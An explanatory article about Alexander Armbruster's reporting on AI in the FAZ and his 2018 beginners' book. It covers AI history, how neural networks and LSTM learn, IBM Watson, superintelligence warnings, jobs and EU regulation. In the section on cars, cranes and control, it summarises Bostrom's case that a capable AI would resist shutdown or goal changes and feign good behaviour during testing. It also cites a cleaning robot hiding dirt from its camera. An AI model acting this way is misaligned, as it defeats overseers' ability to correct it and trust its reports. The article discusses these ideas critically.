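# Alexander Armbruster's reporting on artificial intelligence in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

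## Who is Alexander Armbruster, and how does his work explain AI?

Alexander Armbruster is a German journalist and the editor of *Künstliche Intelligenz für jedermann* ("Artificial Intelligence for Everyone", 2018), an introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for readers new to the subject. The book grew out of a series in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a German national daily. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, the paper's business desk helped popularize the social market economy in West Germany in the 1950s. Politicians and economists such as Ludwig Erhard and Friedrich August von Hayek wrote for it as guests.

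The FAZ began its AI series, "Künstliche Intelligenz", in the summer of 2017, a year after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go and five years before ChatGPT. The series is easy to confuse with the FAZ podcast of the same name. Peter Buxmann and Holger Schmidt host the podcast, not Armbruster, according to TU Darmstadt's *FAZ Podcast Künstliche Intelligenz*.

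### The 2018 book

The title page names Armbruster as editor, and he signed the preface together with "das Autorenteam" (the team of authors). The opening chapter, which contains the book's main explanation of AI, is unsigned, so that explanation can be attributed to the book but not to him personally, although as editor he has some responsibility for it.

In the preface, Armbruster and the team call AI one of the most important developments of our time. They begin with the science-fiction author William Gibson's line that the future is already here but unevenly distributed, and say this applies to AI because no new technology overturns everything at once. They think AI stands out because machines, which have long been stronger than people, now increasingly outdo human brains too, each in its own special area. They want the book to explain what the opportunities and dangers are, who the clever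 minds behind the technology are, and who makes money with it.

The last two questions explain much of the book's structure. Only the first of its four parts explains AI in general, with chapters on the history of the idea, the meaning of intelligence and the effects on the economy. The second and longest part covers companies and their products, including self-driving cars, translation software and automated investment advice. The third part consists mostly of portraits of researchers, and the fourth covers "visions, dangers and the view into the distant future", including weapons, opaque algorithms and an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark. The second and third parts also contain interviews, including one with the head of Google. These two parts make up more than half of the book, so readers learn about the technology largely through the people who build and sell it.

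The team explains in the preface that they deliberately left out the mathematical details and wrote every chapter so that a reader can start with it, briefly repeating important explanations where needed. An explanation that must be short and avoid formulas will usually be an example or an anecdote. They also say that the book focuses especially on Germany and that its examples reflect the state of things at the time of printing. That caveat matters because, eight years later, hardly any of the field's products from 2018 are still current.

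### From Dartmouth to the boom

The opening chapter, "Ein Schnellkurs in Künstlicher Intelligenz" (a crash course in AI), starts with people's hopes for the technology: programs that drive cars, diagnose complicated diseases, save the environment and make everyone richer. It compares some of these hopes to a quasi-religious expectation of salvation, but immediately adds that people also tend to underestimate what AI can do in the near future. The religious comparison still fits. *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (Karger, 2026), a guest article for the FAZ on the field's seventieth anniversary, describes an impression that AI is turning into the "core competence for saving the world", and traces it not only to industry and social media but also to the quality press.

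The chapter begins its history with the event that anniversary marks. In the 1950s John McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for money to hold a conference, and used the term "artificial intelligence" in his application. The conference took place in the summer of 1956. Most participants worked in a branch of mathematics that represents statements and concepts as symbols and draws conclusions by transforming the symbols according to rules. Given the statements "all cats are mammals" and "Minka is a cat", a program based on this approach might conclude that Minka is a mammal. A person has to supply both the facts and the rules.

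The writers give Alan Turing much of the credit for laying the groundwork. In a 1950 article, Turing named language, translation, decision-making and mathematical proof as the areas where computing would progress, which the writers call incredibly far-sighted. They are less reliable on his wartime work, crediting him with the world's first "electromagnetic" computer. The machine he helped design against the German Enigma cipher was electromechanical, and it was not a computer in the modern sense because it could only search for cipher settings.

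The chapter calls McCarthy's term "artificial intelligence" a marketing coup. It quotes the American computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, who thought that under a duller name the same progress would look like what it is, the continuing advance of automation. It also repeats a joke from Chris Bishop, a senior researcher at Microsoft. Whenever a computer beat people at some task, people decided that the task had not needed intelligence after all, so a cynic could define AI as whatever computers cannot do yet. Kaplan thought the label makes ordinary software look grander than it is, while Bishop's joke is about how people talk down achievements once they are used to them. The chapter does not take this further, but a later one discusses what intelligence is.

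After Dartmouth, the American Defense Department financed three AI laboratories in the 1960s, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. IBM later hired three researchers from Carnegie Mellon to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But the writers caution that progress was more uneven than a list of victories suggests. Several periods of high expectation ended in disappointment, and researchers call the lean years that followed "AI winters". The chapter doesn't date them, but historians usually place one in the 1970s, when governments cut funding after early promises had failed, and another in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for "expert systems", programs that stored specialists' knowledge as long lists of hand-written rules.

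The chapter attributes the boom of the 2010s to enormous progress in computing power, huge amounts of available data, and a small group of experts. The first two causes are standard, while the third is less common and suits a book with so many portraits. The group includes Andrew Ng of Stanford, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, whom the chapter describes as the two most important German contributors. The selection was sound, as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, a year after the book appeared.

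Schmidhuber and Hochreiter are included for LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", a method from the 1990s for programs that process sequences, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. At each step the program calculates how much of its stored information to keep, how much to overwrite and how much to pass on, so it can connect a verb at the end of a long German sentence with a subject at the beginning. Google had rebuilt its translation service with LSTM. The choice was reasonable in 2018, but today's chatbots descend from a different design, the "transformer", which researchers at Google published in June 2017, just as the FAZ was starting its series. In a transformer, the program relates all the words of a passage to one another at once.

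### What "learning" means

The chapter uses a single experiment to show what the experts had achieved. In 2011 and 2012, Ng was the driving force behind a project at Google Brain, then a new AI unit of the company. The team linked 16,000 processors and had a program evaluate ten million YouTube videos over several days. By the end, the program could tell certain things apart, including cats, although nobody had programmed it to. "We never told it during training, 'This is a cat'", said Jeff Dean, who led the work with Ng. He added that the program had in effect invented the concept of a cat.

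The book he edited correctly concludes from this that the new hope in AI rests on computers that learn for themselves instead of having knowledge programmed into them. It also gives the key term, "künstliche neuronale Netze" (artificial neural networks). But because the book deliberately leaves out the mathematics, it doesn't explain how a network learns anything about cats, although that step is not difficult.

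A neural network is a program of many connected units that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the sum on in modified form. For two inputs this looks as follows:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (at the first layer, the brightness of two pixels), w₁ and w₂ are the weights, b is a fixed offset, and f is a simple function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training consists of measuring the error E that the network makes and then changing every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

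new w = old w − η · (∂E/∂w)

The fraction measures how strongly the error would grow if the weight rose slightly, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many millions of such steps the network works well. Everything it has "learned", including what a cat looks like, is stored in the values of the weights and not written in the program.

The cat experiment measured error in an unusual way. In the common method, supervised learning, people label the examples beforehand. They show the network pictures of cats and other animals, and the error is the share that it sorts wrongly. The Google team had no labels. Quoc Le, Ng, Dean and colleagues wrote in their 2012 technical paper that they took one small still picture from each of the ten million videos, so the network never watched a video. It had to condense each picture into a shorter description and then rebuild the picture from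 that description. The error was the difference between the original and the copy. A network can only do this well if its units come to respond to patterns that occur often, as cats do on YouTube.

After training, the researchers showed the network test pictures whose content they knew, looked for the unit that reacted most strongly to cats, and found one that picked them out fairly well. They found other units for human faces and human bodies. Dean's phrase about inventing a concept therefore somewhat overstates the result. The network had formed a detector for a recurring visual pattern, and people recognized the pattern as a cat and named it. To sort pictures into some 20,000 categories, the team had to train the network further with labelled examples, and it was right about 16 percent of the time. This was a large improvement on earlier attempts but still far from human vision.

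The cat experiment was not a typical case in 2018, because most of the successes the chapter goes on to list, such as the falling error rates in image recognition, came from supervised learning. It has since become a better example, because a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, learns mostly from vast amounts of text without labels. The model predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts its weights. The correct answers are already in the text, much as they were in the YouTube pictures.

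The writers caution that although the structure of these programs follows the way "we" suppose the brain to work, many researchers have no wish to copy the brain. They want programs that are better than people at particular tasks. The preface also describes machines that each win in one special area. That description fit Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which could each play only one game. It fits much less well now, because one language model can translate, summarise a contract and write a computer program, and nobody built it for any of these tasks in particular.

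### How the expectations turned out

The chapter quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked that statements about the limits of computing tend to sound rather stupid five years later. For that reason, it gives no date for the first car that drives entirely alone or for a computer with enough common sense to hold a discussion much like one with a person. It does say that both seem fairly certain to come. A forecast without a date can hardly fail, so it deserves only limited credit for being right, but many people in 2018 doubted that such a computer would come.

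For cars, the answer depends on what counts as driving alone. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had begun testing cars with nobody at the wheel on public roads in Arizona in late 2017, shortly before the book appeared, so on a literal reading the first car was already driving alone. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cars keep to areas the company has prepared for them, and remote staff can advise a car that is stuck. The service does not meet the harder standard of a car that drives itself wherever a person could.

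Conversation with computers came faster and went further. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and three years later the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's German review *3 Jahre ChatGPT* dealt with the program's practical usefulness in fields such as work and business. By then, a computer's ability to hold a conversation no longer needed discussing. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran an experiment that provides a direct test of the chapter's wording. People chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then decided which was which. When the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without that instruction. Five minutes of small talk is not a long discussion, but the chapter's phrase "hardly different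 from one with a person" is a fair description of the result.

The writers probably had a different route in mind. They thought a computer would need common sense first, and quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who described it as an immense collection of hard-earned practical ideas, of rules and exceptions learned over a lifetime. Language models learned to converse by predicting text, and people still disagree about how much of this common sense they picked up in the process. The chapter also quotes Ng's rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. That has turned out too modest, since language models now write programs and reports that would take a person hours.

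The book handled a product that was already on sale less well. The chapter lists IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, among the current uses of AI and reports that it was helping to treat cancer. As evidence it describes a test that IBM ran with the New York Genome Center, in which Watson took only ten minutes to analyse the genome of a 76-year-old patient with a life-threatening brain tumour and propose a therapy. The test involved only one patient, and IBM, which helped run it, was also Watson's seller. The chapter reports how fast Watson was but does not discuss whether the proposed therapy was good or would have helped the patient.

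There were reasons to doubt Watson before the book went to print. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had shelved its Watson project after spending about 62 million dollars, a cost that university auditors made public in early 2017. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, Watson for Oncology, the version that recommended treatments, had given "unsafe and incorrect" advice. Its trainers had relied largely on a small number of invented patients. In 2022 IBM sold the data and much of the software of its Watson health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, and the business continued under the name Merative.

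## How does his work treat warnings that AI could threaten humanity?

The opening chapter treats people who warn that AI could end badly for humanity much more warily than IBM, whose account of Watson it repeats without question. It reports the warnings, calls parts of the debate apocalyptic and advises readers to give more thought to nearer questions, such as jobs and liability for self-driving cars. The chapter does not carry Armbruster's name.

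### The opening chapter's argument

The warnings first come up in the passage on the 1956 Dartmouth conference. The writers note that there was no internet or smartphone then, and that nobody was making headlines with warnings like those of the British physicist Stephen Hawking and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked whether ever more intelligent computers put humanity's future in question. The writers promise to discuss this in more detail later.

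They return to it four pages later, after describing the hopes behind the boom. Along with the hope, they write, an old and hard-to-define fear of being left behind or overtaken has come back. They see it in the titles of three recent books, *Our Final Invention*, *Smarter than Us* and *Superintelligence*. People worry, they write, about what would follow if someone built an artificial "superbrain" that surpassed the human brain in every respect, though nobody is known to have done so. They find Hawking's prediction the most crushing. He said that computers will overtake people within the next hundred years and that this will be the greatest event in human history, and possibly the last.

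That quotation seems to join remarks from two occasions, and it leaves out an important part of each. At a London conference in May 2015, Hawking predicted that computers would overtake people within a century, and added that people would then have to make sure the computers' goals matched their own. The line about the last event closely matches a May 2014 article in the *Independent* that Hawking wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. There the sentence ends "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Without these endings, Hawking seems to be only predicting disaster, when he was asking people to work on a problem.

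The writers then say they give the subject little room because, for now, it is mainly good for thinking up scary films and novels. They cite the computer scientist William Press, who told a symposium at the American academy of sciences that the speakers could have debated whether robots will take over the world, but the audience would have gone home knowing about as much as before and possibly more frightened. The writers say they made a similar choice for the book. They do not want to withhold the debate entirely, so they touch on it in several places. This is less than the detailed discussion they had promised a few pages earlier.

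They then suggest that the debate may come from some irritation that people currently feel about themselves. They take the idea from Linus Hauser, a Catholic theologian who studies religious themes in science fiction. In an analysis of *Star Wars*, Hauser wrote that people who can no longer confidently speak of themselves as an autonomous "I" come to feel like anonymous grains of existence. The writers leave open whether anyone must feel inferior to a computer that calculates faster, judges better or remembers more. They point out that people have coped well with cars that outrun the fastest sprinter and cranes that lift heavier loads, and that this has "(hopefully)" made nobody jealous. The discussion about foreseeable uses of the technology seems more important to them, and even there they quote Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI),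 warning against premature panic.

Press's remark is a reasonable argument against holding a bad discussion. What an audience learns from a debate about robots taking over depends on what the speakers say, and by 2018 there were arguments a careful reader could examine. Hauser's idea is weaker support. It may explain why the subject grips people, but it has no bearing on whether a superior machine would be dangerous, because people can fear a real danger for poor reasons.

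### What the rest of the book adds

Although the team sided with Press, it gave almost exactly his question a chapter of its own. The chapter closes the first part of the book and is titled "Übernehmen Roboter die Welt?" (are robots taking over the world?), with a subtitle on what readers need to know about the "singularity". It runs to about six pages, twice as many as the chapter on whether AI needs rules. The published sample gives only titles and page numbers for this chapter and the later ones on danger, so it doesn't show what the writers conclude.

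"Singularity" is the name for a supposed point at which machines begin to improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer foresee what happens next. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann, whom the opening chapter quotes on the limits of computing, had used the word in this sense. It comes from mathematics, and a simple model shows why it fits. Let I be a machine's ability and suppose that it works on its own improvement. If its ability grows in proportion to what it already has, growth is exponential, which is fast but never infinite. If every gain also makes the next gain easier to find, the rate may instead grow with the square of the ability:

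dI/dt = kI², which gives I(t) = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

Here I₀ is the ability at the start and k is a constant. At t = 1/(kI₀) the denominator reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite value, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real machine can become infinitely able, since it would run short of chips or electricity first. The model is useful because it isolates the point of disagreement. Believers expect each improvement to make the next one easier, while sceptics expect the easy improvements to run out and growth to slow.

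People still argue about the word "singularity". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has declared that "we are now in the singularity". In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel of DFKI, the institute that Wahlster led in 2018, calls that picture deceptive and warns against the hype.

The other counterweights are in the last part of the book. According to the table of contents, a chapter on machines that wage war has seven pages, as many as any chapter in that part, and one on "undurchsichtige Intelligenzen" (opaque intelligences) has five. In the preface, Armbruster and the team call this part a "speculative look" into the more distant future, with scenarios that may become reality. That description suits the singularity better than these two subjects, because in 2018 armies were already using armed drones and some American courts were using risk scores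 from software whose manufacturer kept its workings secret.

The four-page interview with Tegmark comes just before the afterword and has a hopeful title, "Die Menschheit kann erblühen wie nie zuvor" (humanity can flourish as never before). The opening chapter recommends it because Tegmark has thought about the subject "in a very constructive way". He had published a book on the future of AI, *Life 3.0*, in 2017. *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, Oertelt's English-language interview with him about the book, introduces him as an optimist who nevertheless warns people to think quickly and openly about problems for which they are unprepared. He also told her that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. Despite his optimism, Tegmark took the prospect of superior machines as seriously as Hawking did, and had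 signed the 2014 article with him.

The team placed two mottos before the book's preface, one from Albert Einstein about living in the future and one from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Pichai cautions that society must prepare for AI, use its advantages, minimise its drawbacks and approach it ethically. But he says he would worry about people believing that AI will not happen or will not progress. He adds that this has nothing to do with Google or any other single company, because technology develops anyway. Pichai therefore calls on society to adapt to AI and does not mention the possibility that companies might build it more slowly. He was running one of the companies that would have had to slow down. His motto also suits the book's subtitle, which is about how "we" profit from clever computers.

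### Cars, cranes and control

The comparison with cars and cranes is a good answer to the worry that more capable machines will make people feel inferior. Few people feel smaller because a crane is stronger than they are, and chess players went on enjoying chess after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, is about whether people could keep control of a system more capable than they are. The opening chapter lists the book's title without naming Bostrom or giving his argument.

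Bostrom's argument begins with the claim that intelligence and goals are separate. A machine could be extremely good at pursuing a goal that no sensible person would choose, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He then argues that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it has more money, energy and computing power. A sufficiently intelligent machine would also avoid open resistance while people could still stop it, so its good behaviour during testing would prove little. If it later became much more capable than people, they might be unable to correct a mistake in its goal, and this could go badly even if the machine did not hate them. Bostrom compares the situation to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the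 gorillas themselves.

Cars and cranes differ from a superintelligence because a person decides where the car goes and what the crane lifts. A car is faster than its driver, but it doesn't plan the journey and can't talk the driver out of braking. People control stronger machines by being better at planning, foreseeing trouble and persuading one another. A superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at all three. The comparison with cranes ignores this difference where it matters most, although Armbruster and the team had said in the preface that AI stands out because machines now outdo brains as well as muscles.

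Bostrom's argument also has weaknesses. He reasons about a type of machine that did not exist, and critics reply that engineers will build and correct AI gradually and will have plenty of chances to notice a bad goal while the machine is still weak. Others doubt that a machine trained on human data would pursue a single goal as relentlessly as his examples assume. A beginner could follow these objections, but the opening chapter includes neither them nor Bostrom's argument.

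In the writers' defence, little was known in 2018 about how a very capable general system would behave, and no experiment could test Bostrom's claims about machines that did not exist. Nearer harms were easier to legislate for. A parliament could decide who pays when a self-driving car injures someone, but nobody knew which law would keep a superintelligence under control.

A German-language answer to this appeared as early as 2015 in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion paper by Mannino, Althaus and colleagues for the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus. Its section on superintelligence argued that risks on this scale deserve very serious attention even if they are unlikely. Insurers reason the same way when they multiply the probability of a loss by its size. A chance of one in a thousand that all of the roughly 7.6 billion people then alive would die corresponds to an expected loss of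 7.6 million lives. The calculation is easy to abuse, since anyone can invent a small probability and attach it to an enormous disaster. It also doesn't settle what to do, because that depends on how far a given measure would lower the probability. The size of the disaster gives no guidance if nobody knows of a measure that would lower it.

Researchers had begun to look for such measures, however. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, described how a cleaning robot might go wrong without any superintelligence. It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or cover up dirt so that its camera no longer detects it. These are small versions of Bostrom's problem that engineers could study. Google Brain had also run the cat experiment, so a book about leading companies and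 researchers could have covered this work. Given what was known in 2018, it was reasonable for a beginners' book to put jobs and liability first, but a paragraph on control would also have fitted.

### The debate after the book

No signed article, interview or talk by Armbruster has been found on the March 2023 pause letter, the May 2023 extinction statement or the 2026 calls for a slowdown, so it is unclear whether his view has changed.

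The FAZ covered the pause letter in *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen*, but the report survives as a copy in a university's course materials without an author's name, so it is no evidence of what Armbruster thought. The signatories called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Kahn (2023) reported the appeal on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Harari, whom the opening chapter cites for his alarming warnings, and Tegmark, whom it recommends for his constructive ones, were among the signatories. The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might one day outwit and replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. They also objected to "black box" models,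 whose answers nobody can fully trace, so the letter connects the problem of opaque systems with the fear of losing control.

Since then the warnings have increasingly come from people who build the technology. Graphic News' *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, among the signatories of the May 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the experts whom the opening chapter credits with the boom, also signed it, according to Slashdot's *AI poses risk of extinction, industry leaders warn*. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support international work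 on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, and Josel (2026), in *Tempolimit für KI*, described his demand as a speed limit, not a driving ban. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reported that experts doubted the companies were acting out of altruism. The experts may be right about the motives, but the warnings could still be true even if the companies profit from them.

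## What does his work say about AI companies and European regulation?

The opening chapter of the book Armbruster edited describes AI as a contest in which American, Chinese and German companies spend heavily, in some cases billions, and compete for the same researchers. Its discussion of rules, which predates the EU AI Act, is much shorter. It includes the question of who should pay when a self-driving car causes damage. According to the chapter, many such questions need answers and others have yet to arise.

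### A contest for money and people

The writers name nine companies on their first page. Five are American (Alphabet, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple), three are Chinese (Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba), and one is German, the industrial supplier Bosch. They then mention carmakers, banks, insurers and hedge funds as groups. Judging by the chapter titles, German industry gets more room later, with seven pages on carmakers turning into software companies, five on Siemens and five on how AI relates to "Industrie 4.0", the term for factories with networked machines. Germany therefore appears mostly as a country of manufacturers that add AI to their existing products.

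OpenAI is not on the list. In 2018 it was a non-profit laboratory, four years away from releasing ChatGPT. Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that later became Germany's best-known developer of language models, was not founded until 2019. The book's coverage of hardware was better, with four pages on "the chip maker of artificial intelligence". The title doesn't include a company name, but it probably refers to Nvidia, whose processors most laboratories were already using to train neural networks.

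The writers treat the companies' behaviour as evidence that AI has great potential. Well-known firms are investing in the technology, searching desperately for top talent and retraining their own staff. Google alone offers internal courses for thousands of employees. The writers also quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said AI could improve every institution on the planet, which they take to include every company, every public authority and basically every private household.

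This is weaker evidence than it looks, because spending reflects what managers expect, and managers copy one another. Companies also spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s, shortly before one of the "AI winters" that the same chapter mentions. Bezos also had a commercial interest, since Amazon rents out computing power and AI services to the institutions he was talking about. The companies turned out to be right about the size of the change, but a reader in 2018 could not have known that from their budgets.

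The chapter's account of the competition for researchers is easier to check because it names three leading figures in deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. All three were working for large American companies while holding university posts. Geoffrey Hinton held a chair in Canada and did research for Google, which had set up a team there. Yann LeCun, once Hinton's research assistant, had led Facebook's AI research for four years while teaching in New York. Yoshua Bengio taught in Montreal and advised Microsoft.

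The writers see this as a further sign of the technology's potential. It also raises a problem that they don't discuss in the opening chapter. If the best-informed professors are on company payrolls, a government or newspaper that wants independent advice has fewer people to ask. Hinton illustrated the problem in 2023, when he left Google and said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

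The interviews follow the same pattern. According to the table of contents, three of the book's four are with people from American companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, LeCun of Facebook and a long-serving AI researcher at IBM. The fourth is with the physicist Max Tegmark. None is with someone from a ministry, a trade union or a consumer organisation. The Pichai interview runs to seven pages, more than twice the length of the chapter on rules. The title of LeCun's interview is his demand that computer science become a compulsory school subject, and a later chapter is about programming for five-year-olds, so schooling seems to have been one of the book's answers to the contest. Business journalists often interview executives and star researchers because they have news, but the drawback is that beginners hear the case for the products at length from the people who make them.

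China is the third competitor. The writers mention that it announced an ambitious national AI plan in 2017, and that decision-makers in Germany and the United States took notice. Under the plan, China was to keep up with the world's leaders by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. The German government adopted its own AI strategy in November 2018 and promised three billion euros by 2025.

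The seven-page chapter on China is in the last part, on visions and dangers, rather than in the part about companies, where Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba would have belonged. It is titled "China – wenn Künstliche Intelligenz zur Religion wird" (when artificial intelligence becomes a religion). The title echoes the opening chapter's wary remark about quasi-religious hopes for AI.

### German ideas, American products

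The book's table of contents reflects pride in German research. One chapter is about a German "hotspot" for AI, another lists the country's top laboratories in six pages, and two of the portraits have "ein Deutscher" (a German) in their titles. The opening chapter's main example is LSTM, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's method for processing sequences such as sentences.

LSTM solved a specific problem. When a network reads a text word by word, the error signal that corrects its weights has to travel back through every word. Suppose each step reduces the signal to 90 percent of its strength. After 100 steps about one part in 38,000 is left, and the network cannot learn that the first word mattered for the last. Hochreiter analysed this in 1991 in his diploma thesis in Munich, which Schmidhuber supervised. Their solution was a memory value c, which the network updates by addition:

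new c = f · old c + i · g

Here g is the new information, i is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it enters the memory, and f, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content stays. Along this route, the error signal is multiplied only by f at each step. If f is 0.999, about 90 percent of the signal survives 100 steps. In the 1997 version, f was always 1, so the memory never faded. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins made f adjustable a few years later, because a program that reads one text after another also has to be able to discard old content.

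Google used LSTM to rebuild its translation service in 2016, and its engineers reported about 60 percent fewer errors than with the old system on several major language pairs. The writers are right to call the idea groundbreaking, but their example also shows where Germany was weak. Google could build the product because it had the data, the processors and the customers. Both Germans were also working abroad, Schmidhuber in Lugano and Hochreiter in Linz. The title of one portrait describes Hochreiter as a German whose ideas Google and Apple use and who is researching AI in Upper Austria. German companies could still compete in translation, as DeepL of Cologne showed when it launched its own service in August 2017.

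Hochreiter has since tried to turn his method into a European product. His start-up NXAI, also in Linz, has presented an extended version, and heise online's *xLSTM* reports that it is said to beat pure transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, in numerous benchmarks and to be much more efficient. The efficiency comes from doing less work on long texts. A transformer compares every word of a passage with every other, about a million comparisons for 1,000 words and about 100 million for 10,000. An LSTM takes one step per word, so ten times the text means ten times the work. But it has to fit everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can go back to the original words.

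In *Closing the Gap Between Recurrent and In-Context Learning*, Hochreiter proposes using xLSTM in robotics, self-driving vehicles, drones and autonomous production, where a small computer inside the machine has to respond quickly. The 2018 book placed German industry in the same fields. Hochreiter is describing his own company's technology, though, and speed on a small chip won't by itself win customers from Google or OpenAI.

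### Jobs and liability

The opening chapter's discussion of work relies on Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of DFKI, who expected AI to strongly support human labour but not replace it completely. He applied this to physical work alongside robots and increasingly to mental work alongside "self-learning softbots", meaning programs that act as assistants. He also expected new occupations to appear and old ones to disappear, as in every technical revolution.

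Wahlster's forecast is compatible with large job losses. If AI lets each translator do twice as much work, and lower prices lead customers to order 50% more, the industry needs only 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 of its former staff. A quarter of the translators lose their jobs, even though AI has only "supported" the rest and has not fully replaced human translation. If customers instead order three times as much, the industry hires. Wahlster's sentence covers only what the machine can do, but employment also depends on demand.

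Economists were having a more precise argument at the time about how many jobs could be automated. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn of the ZEW institute in Mannheim examined the separate tasks within each job and found an average of nine percent across 21 OECD countries, since most jobs include something that is hard to automate. Their result supports Wahlster and would have served beginners better than his word alone, particularly as DFKI has companies among its shareholders, and Google had been one since 2015. The eight-page chapter on whether AI will turn the economy upside down would have been the natural place for this dispute.

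The opening chapter raises liability only as a question, but German law already partly answered it. The registered keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even without being at fault, and the compulsory insurance pays, whether a person or a program was steering. Since June 2017 the Road Traffic Act has also allowed drivers to turn away from the traffic while an approved system drives, as long as they stay ready to take over. A pedestrian hit by such a car could therefore expect compensation. It was less clear whether the insurer could recover the money from the manufacturer, because a victim of faulty software has to show that the software was faulty, and the manufacturer holds the evidence. The EU's new product liability directive makes this easier by treating software as a product and letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products that reach the market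 after 9 December 2026.

### Rules, and the years after the book

The first part of the book includes a three-page chapter titled "Braucht es Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz?" (Does artificial intelligence need rules?). Because the title is a question, it doesn't commit the writers to an answer. The chapter also predates the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so it can't show what Armbruster thinks of the Act.

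The Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some uses outright, including real-time biometric surveillance in public places (with exceptions for the police), and requires high-risk systems to meet safety rules before they reach the market (Plattform Lernende Systeme, *AI Act der Europäischen Union*, 2024). Software that sorts job applicants is one example of a high-risk system. The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, increase with the computing power used to train them. The bans took effect in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models, market surveillance and penalties followed on 2 August 2025, when many companies were unsure what to do, according to Kempe-Müller and Wybitul's *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025). Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027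 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

German organisations disagree more about the burdens the Act imposes than about its aim. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, lists legal certainty and "AI made in Europe" as possible advantages, and slower innovation as a danger. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses postponing the high-risk duties and giving relief to small and medium-sized companies. A business journalist could reasonably take either side. A manufacturer like Bosch can afford lawyers and may gain from rules that reassure its customers, while a start-up with ten employees must pay for the same paperwork from a much smaller budget.

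Armbruster's own views on AI companies and European regulation are unknown. No signed article of his on OpenAI, ChatGPT, Aleph Alpha or the AI Act has been found, nor has a later interview that is certainly his. He may well have written several that were missed because much of the FAZ's archive is behind a paywall. Futur III's *Human intelligence and autonomy*, an essay that criticises people for attributing human qualities to machines, quotes Sabine Bendiek, then head of Microsoft Germany, and gives "Armbruster 2019" as its source. The surname and the subject fit, but they don't prove that he conducted the interview. Bendiek said that AI can do many great things but "ultimately it calculates on the basis of large amounts of data". This is close to Jerry Kaplan's complaint in the 2018 book about the label "artificial intelligence", but it is Bendiek's opinion, and her interviewer may not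 have shared it.
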